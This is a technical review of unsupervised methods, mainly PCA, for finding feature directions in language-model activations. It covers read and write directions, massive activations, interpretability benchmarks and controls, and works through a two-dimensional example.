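# Finding Features in Neural Activations Without Task Labels: PCA, ICA, Slow Feature Analysis, Dynamic Mode Decomposition and Tensor Methods

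## Activations, directions and the data these methods work on

A neural network processes an input through a series of layers, each of which passes a list of numbers to the next. In a language model, each layer produces one list for every token (a word or a piece of a word). Interpretability researchers try to find out what these numbers represent. If they have labels, such as sentences marked true or false, they can train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the label from the numbers. Without labels, they have to look for structure in the numbers themselves. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the numbers vary most. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions along which the distribution of values is far from a bell curve. Slow feature analysis looks for directions along which the values change little from one step to the next, and dynamic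 mode decomposition looks for patterns that follow a fixed linear rule over time. Tensor methods work on data with several axes at once, such as documents, positions and layers.

All of these methods are older than the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. They can find a variable that nobody thought to label. But each applies a purely statistical criterion, and a direction can meet that criterion without mattering to the task.

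### Why directions

An activation is the vector of numbers that a network holds at one layer for one token. The architecture fixes its length d, which is 4,096 in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, for example. Most work on transformers takes activations from the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, leave out the normalisation steps and write the residual stream after layer ℓ as

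h_ℓ = h₀ + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), summed over layers k = 1 to ℓ.

Here h₀ is the token's embedding, attention blocks (Attn) carry information between positions, and MLP blocks transform each position separately. Layers only add to the stream, so a later layer can remove something only by adding its negative.

Single coordinates would be the obvious place to look for meaning, but individual neurons often respond to several concepts that seem unrelated. In the residual stream there is a further problem. No operation there singles out the coordinate axes, so one could rotate the whole coordinate system, adjust the weights to match, and have the same model. A feature, meaning whatever in the activation corresponds to a concept, may then lie along any direction, where a direction is a vector of length one. (Trained models do single out a few coordinates in practice, by storing enormous values in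 them.)

The linear representation hypothesis turns this into a claim about networks: features are directions. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, splits an activation x into a part along a feature direction f and a part at right angles to it:

x = αf + x⊥, with α = f · x.

The number α is the projection of x onto f, and under this hypothesis it measures how strongly the feature is present. One argument for the hypothesis is that networks consist largely of linear maps, which can detect a direction and pass it on with little distortion. A fair amount of experimental evidence also supports it. Probes recover sentiment, truthfulness and refusal from single directions, and adding such a direction to the activations changes the corresponding behaviour.

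Braun distinguishes the weak linear representation hypothesis, that some features are approximately linear, from the strong one, that all or nearly all are, and considers the strong one almost certainly false for transformers. As an example of nonlinear features, small recurrent networks can use the length of a vector to tell classes apart rather than to represent the strength of one feature. Barez and colleagues also describe features that spread over several interacting subspaces. A method that returns directions can at best find the linear features.

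### The activation matrix and its two time axes

Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, collected activations without reference to any task. They ran three small language models on documents from a public corpus, cut each document at 1,024 tokens, and saved the residual stream at one million randomly sampled token positions. For each layer, this gives an activation matrix X with a million rows, one per token, and d columns. Each row also reflects the text before its token, because the models processed the tokens in context.

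PCA and ICA give the same answer if the rows are shuffled. Slow feature analysis and dynamic mode decomposition depend on the order of the rows, which random sampling would destroy. A researcher using either method has to store unbroken runs of tokens and must not pair the last token of one document with the first token of the next. Tensor methods keep documents, positions or layers as separate axes of a larger array.

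Two different axes can play the part of time. The first is token position: fix a layer and follow the activations along the text. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured how much activations resemble one another along this axis. They subtracted the mean, scaled the activations so that their average squared length was one, and took the average dot product between activations τ tokens apart,

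c(τ) = average of x_{t−τ} · x_t.

In Google's Gemma 2 9B, this autocorrelation decays more slowly in deep layers than in early ones. To find out why, Cagnetta and Acevedo also trained a small transformer on artificial sentences with a known tree of hidden variables. Variables that stayed encoded over their whole stretch of the sentence accounted for 55 to 95 per cent of the measured autocorrelation. The hidden variables in real text are not known, so there they used features from sparse autoencoders (networks that rebuild an activation from a few entries of a large learned dictionary of directions). Removing the persistent features from the activations lowered the autocorrelation, which is evidence that these features contribute to it.

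Most of this persistence at long lags comes from the text rather than from the model itself. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tracks features over lags of 1 to 512 tokens in natural documents and, as a control, in shuffled ones. Median persistence is still clearly above zero at 512 tokens in natural text, but falls to about zero well before that in shuffled text.

The statistics of activations change along the token axis. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found that the autocorrelation depends on where in the sequence it is measured, and that the number of dimensions the activations occupy grows steadily with position. They also projected each activation onto the span of the activations before it, and 500 tokens of context explained up to 80 per cent of its variance. Even unrelated vectors would explain some of the variance, since 500 of them can span 500 dimensions,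 but Lubana and colleagues plot a baseline for comparison. Methods that compute one average over all positions assume that the process is stationary, meaning that its statistics are the same at every position. For language models this is an approximation, and probably a poor one near the start of a document.

The second axis is depth, along which one token's residual stream is followed from layer to layer. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, recorded the residual stream at the last token of text samples at 64 points in Llama 3.1 8B, before each attention block and each MLP block. With 1,000 samples, this makes an array of 1,000 by 64 by 4,096. For PCA, they merged samples and layers into one list of rows and subtracted a single mean, so any drift of the average activation from layer to layer remains in the data and counts as variance.

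Values of the same coordinate at successive points in the residual stream had correlations above 0.8, even in the earliest layers. Fernando and Guitchounts found this surprising because the space has no special axes. The residual stream's additive form explains at least part of the correlation, since the vector at each point is the previous vector plus one new term.

The token and depth axes suit different questions. The model applies the same weights to new input at each step along the token axis, so slow directions tend to reflect things like topic or speaker. The weights change at each step along the depth axis, where one observes the model processing a single token.

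### A running example in two dimensions

On real activations nobody knows the true features, which makes it hard to see why a method succeeded or failed. A small artificial case helps. Let every activation have two coordinates and consist of two features,

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂.

The vectors a₁ and a₂ are write directions: a₁ is what gets added to the activation when the value z₁ rises by one.

| Feature | Write direction | Values | Variance | Lag-one autocorrelation |
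|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task variable z₁ | a₁ = (1, 0), at 0° | +1 or −1, switching with probability 0.05 per token | 1 | 0.9 |
| Nuisance z₂ | a₂ = (0.5, 0.866), at 60° | Gaussian, independent from token to token | 9 | 0 |

For example, z₁ could mark whether the text is inside a quotation, with an average run of 20 tokens, and z₂ could be some property of the current word. The two are independent. An unsupervised method takes only the sequence of x as input and has to find z₁ from that.

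The first step in nearly every method is centring, which subtracts the mean activation μ from each row. Without it the matrix of average products would be the covariance plus μμᵀ, and a large constant offset would look like a direction of great variance. In the example both means are zero. The covariance matrix C is the average of xxᵀ over the centred rows. Since z₁ and z₂ are independent, their cross terms average out, which leaves

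C = 1 · a₁a₁ᵀ + 9 · a₂a₂ᵀ.

The top-left entry of C is 1 + 9 × 0.25 = 3.25, the bottom-right entry is 9 × 0.75 = 6.75, and both off-diagonal entries are 9 × 0.5 × 0.866 = 3.90. The total variance, which is the sum of the diagonal entries, is 10, and the task variable accounts for one tenth of it.

The lagged covariance C_τ is the average of x_t x_{t+τ}ᵀ, where x_t and x_{t+τ} are activations τ tokens apart. The nuisance contributes nothing to this average, because its value at one token has no relation to its value at the next. Neighbouring values of z₁ agree with probability 0.95 and disagree with probability 0.05, so their average product is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. At lag τ, the average product is 0.9^τ. Hence C₁ = 0.9 · a₁a₁ᵀ, whose only non-zero entry is the 0.9 in its top-left corner.

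The order of the tokens therefore carries information about z₁ that C does not contain. A measure over the whole vector would largely miss this information. Cagnetta and Acevedo's lag-one autocorrelation would be 0.9/10 = 0.09, even though one variable in the activation has an autocorrelation of 0.9.

Whitening is a linear change of coordinates, x → Kx, that gives every direction variance one and makes different coordinates uncorrelated, so KCKᵀ is the identity matrix. One way to build K is to rotate the data onto the axes along which C is diagonal and divide each coordinate by its standard deviation. Whitening also makes the two feature directions, which were 60 degrees apart, perpendicular. In the new coordinates the features contribute (Ka₁)(Ka₁)ᵀ and (3Ka₂)(3Ka₂)ᵀ to the covariance. These two terms must add up to the identity, which in a plane is possible only if Ka₁ and 3Ka₂ are perpendicular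 unit vectors.

Whitening works for any set of uncorrelated features with independent write directions, and it reduces the search to finding the right rotation. The covariance can't identify that rotation, because white data remain white under every rotation. On real data, whitening also amplifies noise along any axis with a very small standard deviation, because it divides by that standard deviation. A common remedy is to drop the axes with the least variance before whitening.

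### Reading a feature and writing it

Recovering z₁ requires a read vector w such that w · x = z₁ for every activation x. The write direction a₁ does not work as the read vector, because a₂ has a component along a₁, so projecting x onto a₁ gives z₁ + 0.5z₂. The 0.5z₂ term has a standard deviation of 1.5, while z₁ has a magnitude of one, so the sign of the projection matches the sign of z₁ only about 75 per cent of the time.

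Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, a study of vision networks, set out the general solution for a signal mixed with a distractor. The read vector has to be orthogonal to the distractor, and its dot product with the signal's write direction has to be one. In the example the distractor lies at 60 degrees, so w must lie at −30 degrees (150 degrees would reverse the sign). The unit vector there is (0.866, −0.5). Dividing it by 0.866, its dot product with a₁, gives

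w = (1, −0.577).

Then w · a₁ = 1 and w · a₂ = 0.5 − 0.577 × 0.866 = 0, so w · x = z₁ exactly.

The second coordinate of w is nonzero because it cancels the nuisance, even though z₁ never affects the second coordinate of x. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014) describes this problem in brain recordings, where a classifier can give weight to a sensor whose signal is independent of the process under study. Anyone who uses a probe's weights to infer where a model stores a feature can be misled in the same way.

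The reverse error occurs when someone uses a read vector to change the model. Adding w to an activation raises z₁ by 1.33 and lowers z₂ by 0.67, whereas adding a₁ raises z₁ by one and leaves z₂ alone. Fortunately the covariance converts one kind of vector into the other. The formula that Doumanoglou and colleagues take over from the neuroimaging work is

a = cov(x, z) / var(z), with z = w · x,

which equals Cw divided by wᵀCw. With the numbers above, Cw is (1, 0) and wᵀCw is 1, so the result is a₁. The conversion relies on the nuisance being uncorrelated with the feature.

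Read and write directions coincide if all write directions are orthogonal, but in trained models they seem to differ. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports an average cosine of 0.57 between the vector an autoencoder uses to detect each feature and the vector it uses to write the feature back. This is equivalent to an angle of about 55 degrees, compared with 30 degrees in the running example. The cosine was lower for features that closely resembled another feature, as expected from the geometry.

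### What makes transformer activations difficult

Real activations are messier than the running example. The most conspicuous problem is massive activations, which are enormous values that a few coordinates take at a few tokens, typically the first in the sequence. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces this observation to 2021 work on GPT-2.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced these values through the blocks of several Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks inject them, and one or a few late blocks cancel them by adding the same values with opposite sign. Qwen3 8B has 72 blocks, counting attention and MLP blocks separately. Block 14 injects the values, and blocks 70 and 72 cancel them. The blocks in between typically add values a hundred to a thousand times smaller to the affected coordinates. The vectors at these tokens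 are nearly constant, and Sun and colleagues compare them to extra model parameters. They also suppressed the massive activations by changing the architecture and training, without making the models worse at language modelling.

Rare, very large activations can dominate a coordinate's variance. If ordinary tokens have variance one in a coordinate and one token in a thousand has the value 1,000, the variance rises to about 1,000. Centring does not help, because it subtracts only the mean, which is about one here. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) notes that in models with strong massive activations, the mean vector also concentrates on those coordinates. The massive values barely change across dozens of blocks, so a search for directions that change slowly with depth would find them too.

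Researchers can leave out the first token or, as Liu and Han did, divide every activation by its length before centring. On a million activations from GPT-2 Small, their ICA routine met its strict convergence test in 8 of 12 layers with normalised rows and in only 2 with raw ones. With 100,000 activations it met the test in 7 layers either way, so the benefit is not consistent. Normalisation also discards any information carried by an activation's length.

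Even without these outliers, variance differs across directions, and a direction with high variance may carry no information about the task. The example has a mild form of this problem, with a nuisance variable nine times as strong as the task variable.

In superposition, a network represents more features than its activation space has dimensions by using directions that overlap. With more than d features, the directions cannot all be orthogonal, so an active feature also shows up in the projection onto every direction that is not orthogonal to its own. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) calls this interference. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. The usual evidence for it is neurons that respond to several concepts, but such neurons can also arise when there are no more features than neurons.

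If the hypothesis holds, it limits any method that returns at most d linear components. If the example had a third feature, with a write direction in the same plane but not parallel to the other two, a read vector for z₁ would have to be orthogonal to two non-parallel directions. In a plane, only the zero vector is orthogonal to both, so no linear projection could isolate z₁, however much data one had. Approximate reading would still work at tokens where few features are active, and sparse autoencoders rely on that.

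## How to measure whether a direction matters for a task

The claim that an unsupervised method found a task direction can mean three things. Span recovery means that some weighted sum of the components the method keeps reproduces the direction. Component recovery means that a single component matches the direction. Ranked recovery means that the method also ranks that component near the top by its own criterion, such as variance for PCA.

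Suppose a method returns two components for the running example, first a unit vector at 60° and then one at −30°. The method achieves span recovery trivially, because any two independent directions span the plane. It also achieves component recovery, because the component at −30° is parallel to the read vector w. But it fails at ranked recovery, because its first component mostly follows the nuisance. It is easy to look at both components here, but someone with 4,096 components and no labels will probably look at only the first few dozen and miss the one that matters.

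Span recovery is enough for compressing activations before training a probe. Component recovery is enough for someone who has labels to search with, or who can recognise the right component from the texts that activate it most. Someone who doesn't know what to look for needs ranked recovery, which is when an unsupervised method would be most useful. Most published tests use labels to pick the component, so they measure component recovery but don't test the ranking.

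### Four measures

The simplest measure is the cosine between a component u and a supervised direction v. For unit vectors it is |u · v|, with the absolute value because the sign of a component is usually arbitrary. The supervised direction often comes from the difference of class means,

v = (mean of x over positive examples) − (mean of x over negative examples),

or from the weights of a trained probe. These are not interchangeable. In the running example the difference of class means is 2a₁, which points along the write direction, while the best probe is the read vector w, 30 degrees away. A component that matches one of them perfectly has a cosine of only 0.87 with the other.

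The threshold for a high cosine depends on the number of dimensions d. Two random directions have a typical cosine of 1/√d in magnitude, or 0.016 for d = 4,096, and the highest cosine between a given direction and 4,096 random ones is about 0.06. A cosine of 0.3 is therefore far above chance, but 91 per cent of the supervised direction's squared length is orthogonal to the component.

For whole subspaces, the equivalent measure is a set of principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. Each later angle is the smallest one between vectors perpendicular to the pairs already found. If the columns of U and V are orthonormal bases of the two subspaces, the cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of UᵀV. For example, two different planes through the origin in three dimensions share a line, so one principal angle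 is zero, and the other is the ordinary angle between the planes.

To measure span recovery of a single direction v, one needs only one angle, with

cos θ = ‖Uᵀv‖,

the length of v's projection onto the subspace. (ICA components are generally not orthogonal, so one has to orthonormalise them first.) A random subspace of k dimensions gives a cosine of about √(k/d), which means that 1,024 random directions out of 4,096 already reach 0.5.

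The scores of k components, s_i = u_i · x, can also serve as inputs to a probe, typically a logistic regression:

P(positive) = σ(b + β₁s₁ + … + β_k s_k),

where σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The measure is the probe's accuracy on examples held out from its training. High accuracy shows that the components carry information about the task. Barez and colleagues urge care over what one concludes from such information, and a model need not use everything that a probe can read.

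The remaining measure is how much the output changes, for example in the probability of the correct answer, after we alter the activation x and let the model finish its computation. Removing a unit direction u usually means projecting it out, x → x − (u · x)u. Adding a direction a means x → x + αa, where α sets the strength.

Projecting out a direction can leave part of a feature in the activation, even when the direction reads that feature perfectly. In the running example, the component at −30° reads z₁ perfectly, but projecting it out leaves (0.5z₁ + z₂)a₂, which still contains z₁. Subtracting (w · x)a₁ instead leaves exactly z₂a₂, because it measures the feature with the read vector w and removes it along the write direction a₁.

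For the two components above, the measures come out as follows.

| Measure | Component at 60° | Component at −30° |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the read vector w | 0 | 1 |
| Cosine with the write direction a₁ | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| Probe accuracy for z₁ from this component | 57% | 100% |
| Probe accuracy for z₁ after projecting it out | 100% | 57% |

### Sparse probing and targeted probe perturbation

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) is a set of eight tests for sparse autoencoders. It includes a PCA baseline, fitted on 200 million activations, with every principal component treated as an autoencoder feature. Liu and Han used two of the tests, sparse probing and targeted probe perturbation, to evaluate ICA.

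Sparse probing uses 35 yes-or-no questions about properties of texts, such as the profession in a biography, the language of a document or the topic of a news article. The method has four steps for each question.

1. Take 4,000 labelled texts for training and 1,000 for testing, and cut each to 128 tokens.
2. Compute the value of every component at every token, and average over the text.
3. Compare each component's mean on positive and negative training texts, and keep the k components with the largest difference. Karvonen and colleagues use k = 1, 2 and 5.
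4. Train a logistic regression on those k numbers and report its accuracy on the test texts.

The procedure first uses labels in step 3, before it trains the probe. *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes the k = 1 test as finding the single best feature for a given concept. A component that a method ranks last can therefore score as well as one it ranks first.

Targeted probe perturbation tests whether different concepts are represented in different components. It uses sets of classes, such as the professions accountant, architect, attorney, dentist and filmmaker.

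1. Train one probe per class on the activations, and record its accuracy A_j.
2. For each class i, use a trained probe to find the components that contribute most to that class.
3. Set those components to zero and run all the probes again. Let A_{i,j} be the accuracy of the probe for class j after removing the components chosen for class i.
4. Subtract the average damage to the other classes' probes from the average damage to the intended ones:

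S = mean over i of (A_i − A_{i,i}) − mean over i ≠ j of (A_j − A_{i,j}).

The formula here reverses the sign of the published one because Karvonen and colleagues treat high scores as good. If removing the "dentist" components lowers the dentist probe's accuracy from 90 to 60 per cent and that of the other probes from 90 to 88 per cent, that class contributes 30 − 2 = 28 points.

Karvonen and colleagues apply this intervention to stored activations and compute the score using only probes. They never run the rest of the language model, so the intervention doesn't measure the model's behaviour.

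The score is also unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) repeated each test five times on the same autoencoder with different random seeds. When the test removed 50 components, the average score was 0.094, and two single runs would have to differ by 0.083 to count as a real difference. With 500 components, the noise was smaller relative to the score, but scores fell as autoencoders trained for longer, which would imply that training makes them worse. Karvonen and colleagues had themselves found higher scores for autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised model than for those trained on the finished model, though they warn that probes on the random model start from a lower accuracy, which makes the comparison unreliable.

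Chanin recommends against using the test at all. I would still give some weight to large differences between unlike methods, but little to small ones.

Sparse probing was more reliable. With k = 1, two runs had to differ by at least 0.035 in accuracy to be distinguishable, and a newer version with 113 datasets instead of five lowered this threshold to 0.004.

Chanin also measured component recovery without task labels, using artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions. Chanin paired each autoencoder direction with a different known direction, choosing the pairs to maximize the total absolute cosine, then averaged the cosines over the pairs. This measure can't be used on real language models because their true directions are unknown.

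### AxBench and MIB

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested both detection and control in *AXBENCH*. They took 500 concepts from automatically generated descriptions of autoencoder features and had a language model write texts for each one. Each concept's training set has 72 texts that express it and 72 that don't. The evaluation texts include hard negatives, which use a related word in a different sense.

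For detection, each method supplies a direction w, and the projections h · w of a text's activations h give the text a score. Wu and colleagues report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a random positive text scores higher than a random negative one. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5.

For steering, Wu and colleagues add αw to the activations while the model answers ordinary instructions. A judge model gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2, and any rating of zero makes the score zero. They try 14 strengths per concept, choose the best on half of the instructions and report the score on the other half.

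Their PCA baseline uses only the first principal component, which makes this one of the few tests of whether PCA ranks the concept's direction first. But they compute that component from the positive texts alone, so task labels have already been used to select the data, and centring subtracts whatever the concept adds equally to every token. Computing the component from all the texts made no significant difference.

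On the same benchmark, the choice of component strongly affected detection. Wu and colleagues got an average AUROC of 0.70 when they picked an autoencoder feature by its automatic description, and 0.92 when they used the training labels to pick one from the same autoencoder. Using the labels did not improve steering (0.157, against 0.165 with the descriptions), so the component that best detects a concept need not be the best one for producing it.

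*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), requires the output to change in the specific way that a hypothesis predicts. The hypothesis is a small causal model of the task. For two-digit addition, this model contains a variable that records whether to carry a one.

Take 17 + 25 as the base input and 30 + 47 as the counterfactual. The base needs a carry and the counterfactual doesn't. Setting the carry variable to its counterfactual value makes the causal model answer 32 instead of 42. One then makes the corresponding change in the language model. For a single component u, this replaces the base activation x_b with

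x_b + (u · x_c − u · x_b)u,

where x_c is the activation for the counterfactual. If the language model now answers 32 as well, the pair counts as a success. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of pairs on which the two outputs agree. Mueller and colleagues leave out examples that the language model gets wrong to begin with.

PCA and autoencoders produce their components without using the causal model, but the benchmark then trains a mask that selects the components with the highest interchange accuracy. This again measures component recovery, by either a single component or a small group. In the follow-up competition, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), entrants had to submit the transformation, its inverse and the indices of the components that encode the variable.

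Mueller and colleagues include two reference points, distributed alignment search and swapping the whole activation vector. Distributed alignment search learns its directions with supervision from the causal model, so its score shows roughly what a linear method can achieve. Swapping the whole vector isolates nothing, yet on easy science questions it transferred the answer token in Gemma 2 2B with 100 per cent accuracy at the best layer and 63 per cent averaged over layers. A near-perfect score at one chosen layer is therefore weak evidence that a method has isolated anything.

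### Controls

Random directions are the most basic control, and they have to go through the same selection as the real components. In the running example, the best of ten random directions typically lies about 8 degrees from w and predicts z₁ with an accuracy of 97 to 99 per cent. Someone who picked it using labels could easily conclude that the method that produced it worked. The effect is far weaker in thousands of dimensions, but the number of candidates also grows. An autoencoder with 65,000 features offers many more chances of a lucky match than PCA, which has at most d components.

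Choosing the most accurate of many directions also inflates its accuracy on the examples used to choose it. With 100 balanced examples, the best of 4,096 coin-flipping classifiers gets nearly 70 per cent right. Testing the chosen direction on held-out examples reveals this kind of luck. But a random direction can carry some information about the task and pass that test, so a claim that a direction matters also needs a comparison with random directions.

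An untrained model is a stricter control. Karvonen and colleagues found that a probe on the residual stream of a randomly initialised model reached 84 per cent accuracy on their sparse probing tasks, compared with 94 per cent for the trained model. Much of such probes' accuracy must therefore come from the words in the input.

For methods that use token order, the natural control is to shuffle the tokens. One can shuffle the text before the model processes it, which changes the activations, or shuffle the stored activations, which changes only their order. In the running example, shuffling the stored activations leaves the covariance C unchanged but reduces the lagged covariance C₁ from 0.9 · a₁a₁ᵀ to about zero. If a method still returns the same direction after this shuffle, it didn't get that direction from the order of the tokens.

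The difference of class means tests whether a layer has a usable linear direction for a concept. It needs labels but no training, and it did as well as any other method in Wu and colleagues' detection test. If both it and an unsupervised method fail, the layer may simply have no such direction.

Comparing a method with PCA at the same number of components, k, separates the benefit of the method from the benefit of keeping k numbers. This comparison matters particularly for ICA. If ICA first reduces the data to the top k principal components, its k components span the same subspace, so an unregularised linear probe on all k gives the same result for both methods. ICA can then do better only on individual components or small groups of them.

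### Task knowledge without labels

An analysis that uses no labels can still depend on knowing the task, most often through the choice of prompts. A researcher who runs PCA on a thousand arithmetic problems has already removed most other sources of variation, and may find a direction that PCA on general text would rank much lower. Liu and Han avoid this by sampling a public corpus at random.

Contrast pairs add more information about the task. Suppose each pair of inputs in the running example has the same z₂ and opposite values of z₁. The difference between the two activations is then ±2a₁. The nuisance cancels, so PCA on the differences finds only the direction of a₁. If the pairs are drawn at random instead, the covariance of the differences is 2C, and PCA returns the same components as on the original data. The improvement therefore comes entirely from the pairing, which supplies as much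 information as labels would.

The choice of layer, token position, number of components and steering strength can also depend on task results. Mueller and colleagues search over layers and a few token positions, and they report the average result over layers next to the best one, which shows how much the choice of layer matters. Wu and colleagues search over 14 steering strengths. Liu and Han choose the number of ICA components without using a task, by halving it until the algorithm converges.

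LeVi, David and Fomin (2026), in *Unsupervised Features Mining via Activation Geometry*, present a method that uses no human labels but states the task outright. Mining via Activation Geometry prepends one question Q to every input p, for example whether an object can be found in the desert. With m(·) for the activation at the last token of the final block, the shift caused by the question is

Δ(p) = m(Q followed by p) − m(p).

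The model's own yes-or-no answer then divides the inputs into two classes. LeVi and colleagues define eight ways of combining activations with and without the question, and train a logistic regression on each to predict the model's answer.

On 80 objects, the best of the eight raised the AUROC for the desert question from 0.91 to 0.94 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.86 to 0.96 in Gemma 2 9B, compared with activations without the question. The gains for detecting malicious prompts were small, from 0.56 to 0.60 and from 0.62 to 0.66. Reporting the best of eight favours the method somewhat. The method's task is also easier when the activation includes the question, because the model computes its yes-or-no answer from that same activation.

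The steering results show that the useful information came from the model's answers to the researcher's question. LeVi and colleagues took the average shift for inputs that the model answered with yes, subtracted the average for those it answered with no, and added the resulting direction to the activations for 12 neutral objects, such as a piano. In both models, this changed 11 or 12 of the answers from no to yes, although in Llama the added vector had to be as long as the activation itself. The plain average shift, which ignores the model's answers, changed at most two. The successful direction is a difference of class means that uses the model's answers as labels.

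## Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance

PCA is the oldest of the five methods. Karl Pearson described it in 1901 and Harold Hotelling in 1933. It was also among the first tools used to study the inside of a neural network. Barez and colleagues cite 1991 work in which Jeffrey Elman applied PCA to a small recurrent network to follow its hidden state as the network processed a sentence word by word. Interpretability researchers now use PCA mainly to compress or plot activations, and as a baseline for newer methods.

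### Two derivations

For a unit vector u, the scores u · x have variance uᵀCu, where C is the covariance of the centred activations. PCA looks for the u that makes this variance largest. Setting the derivative to zero, with the length of u held at one, gives

Cu = λu.

So u must be an eigenvector of C, a vector that C scales without rotating. Multiplying both sides of Cu = λu by uᵀ shows that the eigenvalue λ is the variance along u, so the first component is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. Each later component is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to all the earlier ones, which is the eigenvector with the next largest eigenvalue. The scores of different components are uncorrelated because their covariance is u_iᵀCu_j = λ_j u_iᵀu_j = 0.

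One can also start from compression. Suppose we may keep only k numbers per activation and want to rebuild the activation from them as accurately as possible. If the columns of U are k perpendicular unit vectors, the numbers are Uᵀx and the rebuilt activation is UUᵀx. By Pythagoras, the error is

average of ‖x − UUᵀx‖² = total variance − Σ u_iᵀCu_i, summed over i = 1 to k.

The total variance doesn't depend on U, so minimizing the error also maximizes the retained variance. The same eigenvectors therefore solve both problems, and the remaining error is the sum of the discarded eigenvalues.

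Software usually finds the components by computing the singular value decomposition of the centred activation matrix, X = PSQᵀ, without forming the covariance matrix. The columns of Q are the components. Each column of P holds one component's scores for every row of the data, scaled to length one, and the squared diagonal entries of the diagonal matrix S are proportional to the variances. Fernando and Guitchounts computed their components from Llama 3.1 8B this way.

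### What PCA assumes

PCA returns components for any data set, because every data set has a covariance matrix and every covariance matrix has eigenvectors. Interpreting these components as features assumes that the features' write directions are perpendicular, like the components themselves. The features must also have large variance for the first few components to show them.

PCA also uses only the mean and covariance of the data. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) illustrates this with three data sets that have identical principal components: a single Gaussian cloud, several Gaussian clouds, and a line drawing of a dinosaur. PCA describes the single cloud completely but misses the clusters in the second data set and the dinosaur in the third.

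Even if both assumptions hold, PCA can't find the features when their variances are equal. If two features with perpendicular write directions both have variance one, the covariance in their plane is the identity matrix. Every direction in the plane is then an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue, so the axes the software returns depend on sampling noise. Whitened data are the extreme case because every direction has equal variance.

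Nearly equal variances cause almost as much trouble. With n independent Gaussian samples, noise rotates two components towards each other by a typical angle of about

√(λᵢλⱼ/n) / |λᵢ − λⱼ| radians,

as long as this is small. For variances of 1.1 and 1.0 and a thousand samples, the angle is almost 20 degrees. For variances of 9.3 and 0.7 it is about half a degree. A researcher who wants to interpret single components should therefore check whether they come back on a second sample. When two of them have similar variances, only the plane they span may be stable.

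### The running example

The covariance matrix from the first section has 3.25 and 6.75 on its diagonal and 3.90 off it. Its eigenvalues add up to the total variance of 10, and their product is the determinant, 6.75. Solving for them gives 5 ± √18.25, or 9.27 and 0.73.

| | Component at 57.1° | Component at −32.9° |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the variance | 92.7% | 7.3% |
| Correlation with the task variable z₁ | 0.18 | 0.98 |
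| Correlation with the nuisance z₂ | 0.98 | −0.18 |
| Accuracy of its sign for z₁ | 57% | nearly 100% |
| Angle to the read vector w | 87.1° | 2.9° |
| Angle to the write direction a₁ | 57.1° | 32.9° |

Keeping only the first component retains 93 per cent of the variance but loses almost everything about the task. The usual rules for choosing the number of components would not prevent this. Course notes from SOCR, a statistics resource at the University of Michigan, describe two of them, parallel analysis and the broken-stick rule. Parallel analysis compares each eigenvalue with those of data in which the coordinates are unrelated. Shuffling each coordinate separately would leave variances of 6.75 and 3.25 here, so the rule keeps the first component, with an eigenvalue of 9.27, and discards the second, with an eigenvalue of 0.73. The broken-stick rule compares the shares of variance with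 the average lengths of the pieces of a randomly broken stick, which are 75 and 25 per cent for two pieces. The shares here are 93 and 7 per cent, so this rule also keeps only the first component.

The discarded component reads the task variable so well because the read vector has to avoid the nuisance, and a direction that avoids the strongest source of variance will have little variance itself. In two dimensions there is only one such direction, but in 4,096 dimensions there may be thousands of low-variance components, and PCA does not distinguish those that carry a task variable from those that carry noise.

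As a write direction, the component at −32.9° is off by 33 degrees. Adding it to an activation raises z₁ by 1.15 but lowers z₂ by 0.63. The formula that converts a read vector into a write direction, Cu divided by uᵀCu, returns u because Cu = λu, so it doesn't correct the error. PCA gives every component the same direction for reading and writing, so it can't represent a feature for which the two differ.

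The result depends heavily on the variances. If we swap them, so that the task variable has variance 9 and the nuisance variable has variance 1, the first component lies at 2.9° and correlates 0.98 with the task variable. If both have variance 1, the components lie at 30° and −60°. The component at 30° lies halfway between the two write directions and correlates 0.71 with each feature, so it is an equal mixture of the two, although it looks like a single strong feature.

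### Centring and massive activations

Skipping centring can distort components unrelated to the mean. Suppose every activation in the example also contains a constant offset of 10 along the second coordinate. Without centring, the leading direction moves to 87.8° and accounts for 97 per cent of the average squared length, although it mostly describes the offset. The other direction must stay perpendicular to it, so it moves from −32.9° to −2.2°, and its correlation with z₁ falls from 0.98 to 0.58.

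The results of PCA depend on which mean is subtracted. Fernando and Guitchounts subtracted a single mean, which left the drift between layers in their data. Subtracting a separate mean for each layer would have removed it. Comparisons also need shared axes. Hadid, Abdelhedi and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Trajectories*, a guide to PCA for human brain recordings, point out that components fitted separately to different conditions or people form different coordinate systems, so positions in them can't be compared directly. The same applies to components fitted separately to two layers or two sets of prompts.

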